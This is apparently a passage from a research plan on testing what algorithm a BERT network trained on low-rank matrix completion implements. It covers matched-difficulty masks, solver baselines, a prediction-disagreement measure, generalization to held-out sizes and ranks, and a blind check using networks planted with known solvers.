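The test can compare 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 matrices of rank 2 at matched difficulty by leaving exactly 34 and 51 entries visible, in random positions. Both settings then have 1.42 visible entries per free parameter. The middle column shows what happens if the share of hidden entries stays fixed instead.

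| | 7 × 7 | 10 × 10, same share hidden | 10 × 10, same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free parameters | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Visible entries | 34 | 69 | 51 |
| Visible entries per free parameter | 1.42 | 1.92 | 1.42 |
| Share hidden | 31% | 31% | 49% |
| Masks with a row or column too sparse to recover | 3% | 0.2% | 12% |
| Unavoidable error from those rows and columns (% of entry variance) | 0.6% | 0.03% | 1.3% |

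Fixing the ratio removes most of the larger matrices' advantage but leaves more sparse rows and columns, so even a perfect method would have about twice the error at 10 × 10. The main score should therefore include only masks that allow exactly one completion, which Singer and Cucuringu's check can identify. The other masks should be scored separately.

Dividing the error on hidden entries by the entry variance, which is r/9 for uniform factors, puts errors at different ranks on one scale. It helps to use about 10,000 test matrices per setting, because BERT's masked error varied by about 10% between test batches. If those batches had 256 matrices each, 10,000 would reduce the variation to under 2%.

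To test the network on new sizes, researchers can train it on rank-2 matrices of sizes 6, 7 and 9, with 20% to 50% of the entries hidden, and hold out sizes 8 and 10. Each entry gets one label for its row and another for its column, drawn at random from 15 row labels and 15 column labels. The network then trains on every label it will need for a 10 × 10 matrix, and it no longer has to count tokens to find the end of a row.

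Larger matrices can still dilute attention. If a head gives each of five useful entries 20 times as much weight as each remaining entry, those five receive 69% of the attention in a 7 × 7 matrix but only 51% in a 10 × 10 matrix. Training on several sizes favors networks that compensate for this. If the trained network succeeds on 8 × 8 matrices but fails on 10 × 10 matrices, dilution is a possible cause.

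**The test should include two benchmarks.** One is alternating minimization with the correct rank, run from several starting points until it converges. The other is an estimate of the posterior mean from sampled factors. If the sampler works, the average squared error of the posterior mean should equal the average variance of the sampled values for matrices drawn from the distribution the sampler assumes. If a network clearly beats the estimate on average for these matrices, the sampler is wrong.

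**Compare entries as well as errors.** For the network and each candidate solver, calculate

D = (average squared difference between their predictions) / (sum of their mean squared errors).

D is 0 if two methods make identical predictions and about 1 if their mistakes are unrelated. D works best on uniquely completable masks where both methods make some errors. On entries that can't be recovered, two different methods may both predict values near zero and so make the same mistake.

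This check trains ten networks from different random starting weights and calculates D for each pair. If the networks typically differ from each other by 0.3, a D of 0.3 between a network and a solver is as good a match as one could expect. Each network trains until its error drops below half the entry variance and then levels off, up to a fixed maximum number of steps. Any network whose error never drops that far is reported separately.

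The candidates give different predictions for new sizes and ranks, so these predictions should be stated before testing. The rank-3 test uses 72 visible entries, which keeps the ratio at about 1.4.

| If the network uses | 10 × 10, rank 2 | 10 × 10, rank 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating minimization with a built-in rank of 2 | Nearly correct | Same mistakes as a rank-2 solver |
| A solver that adapts to the rank | Nearly correct | Nearly correct |
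| Nuclear norm minimization | Same mistakes as a nuclear norm solver | Same mistakes as a nuclear norm solver |
| A rule tied to the training sizes | Error near or above the entry variance | Error near or above the entry variance |

These predictions apply when the mask is uniquely completable and the solver converges. If a solver stops early, the prediction is the entries it produces after the same number of rounds on each test matrix. The table leaves out the posterior mean, which gives no prediction at rank 3 after rank-2 training.

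One way to check the procedure is to run it on networks trained to contain a known solver. Some would contain alternating minimization and others gradient descent on the factors, with the steps assigned to particular layers as in InterpBench. Tracr would be less practical because its attention layers accept only categories. The matrix entries in BERT's training data can take 401 values, so a lookup table for the product of two entries would need about 160,000 cells.

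The two solvers produce different intermediate results. In the 2 × 2 example, where the correct answer is 6, alternating minimization estimates 4 after one round. Gradient descent estimates 1.32 after one step if all factors start at 1 and the step size is 0.1. The planted networks must reproduce these intermediate values accurately enough that the two solvers can be told apart.

One group could prepare six such networks, tossing a coin to choose the solver for each, and a second group could analyze them without knowing the choices. The second group would have a 1 in 64 chance of identifying all six solvers by guessing. If it gets several wrong, it should fix the procedure before applying it to ordinary networks.
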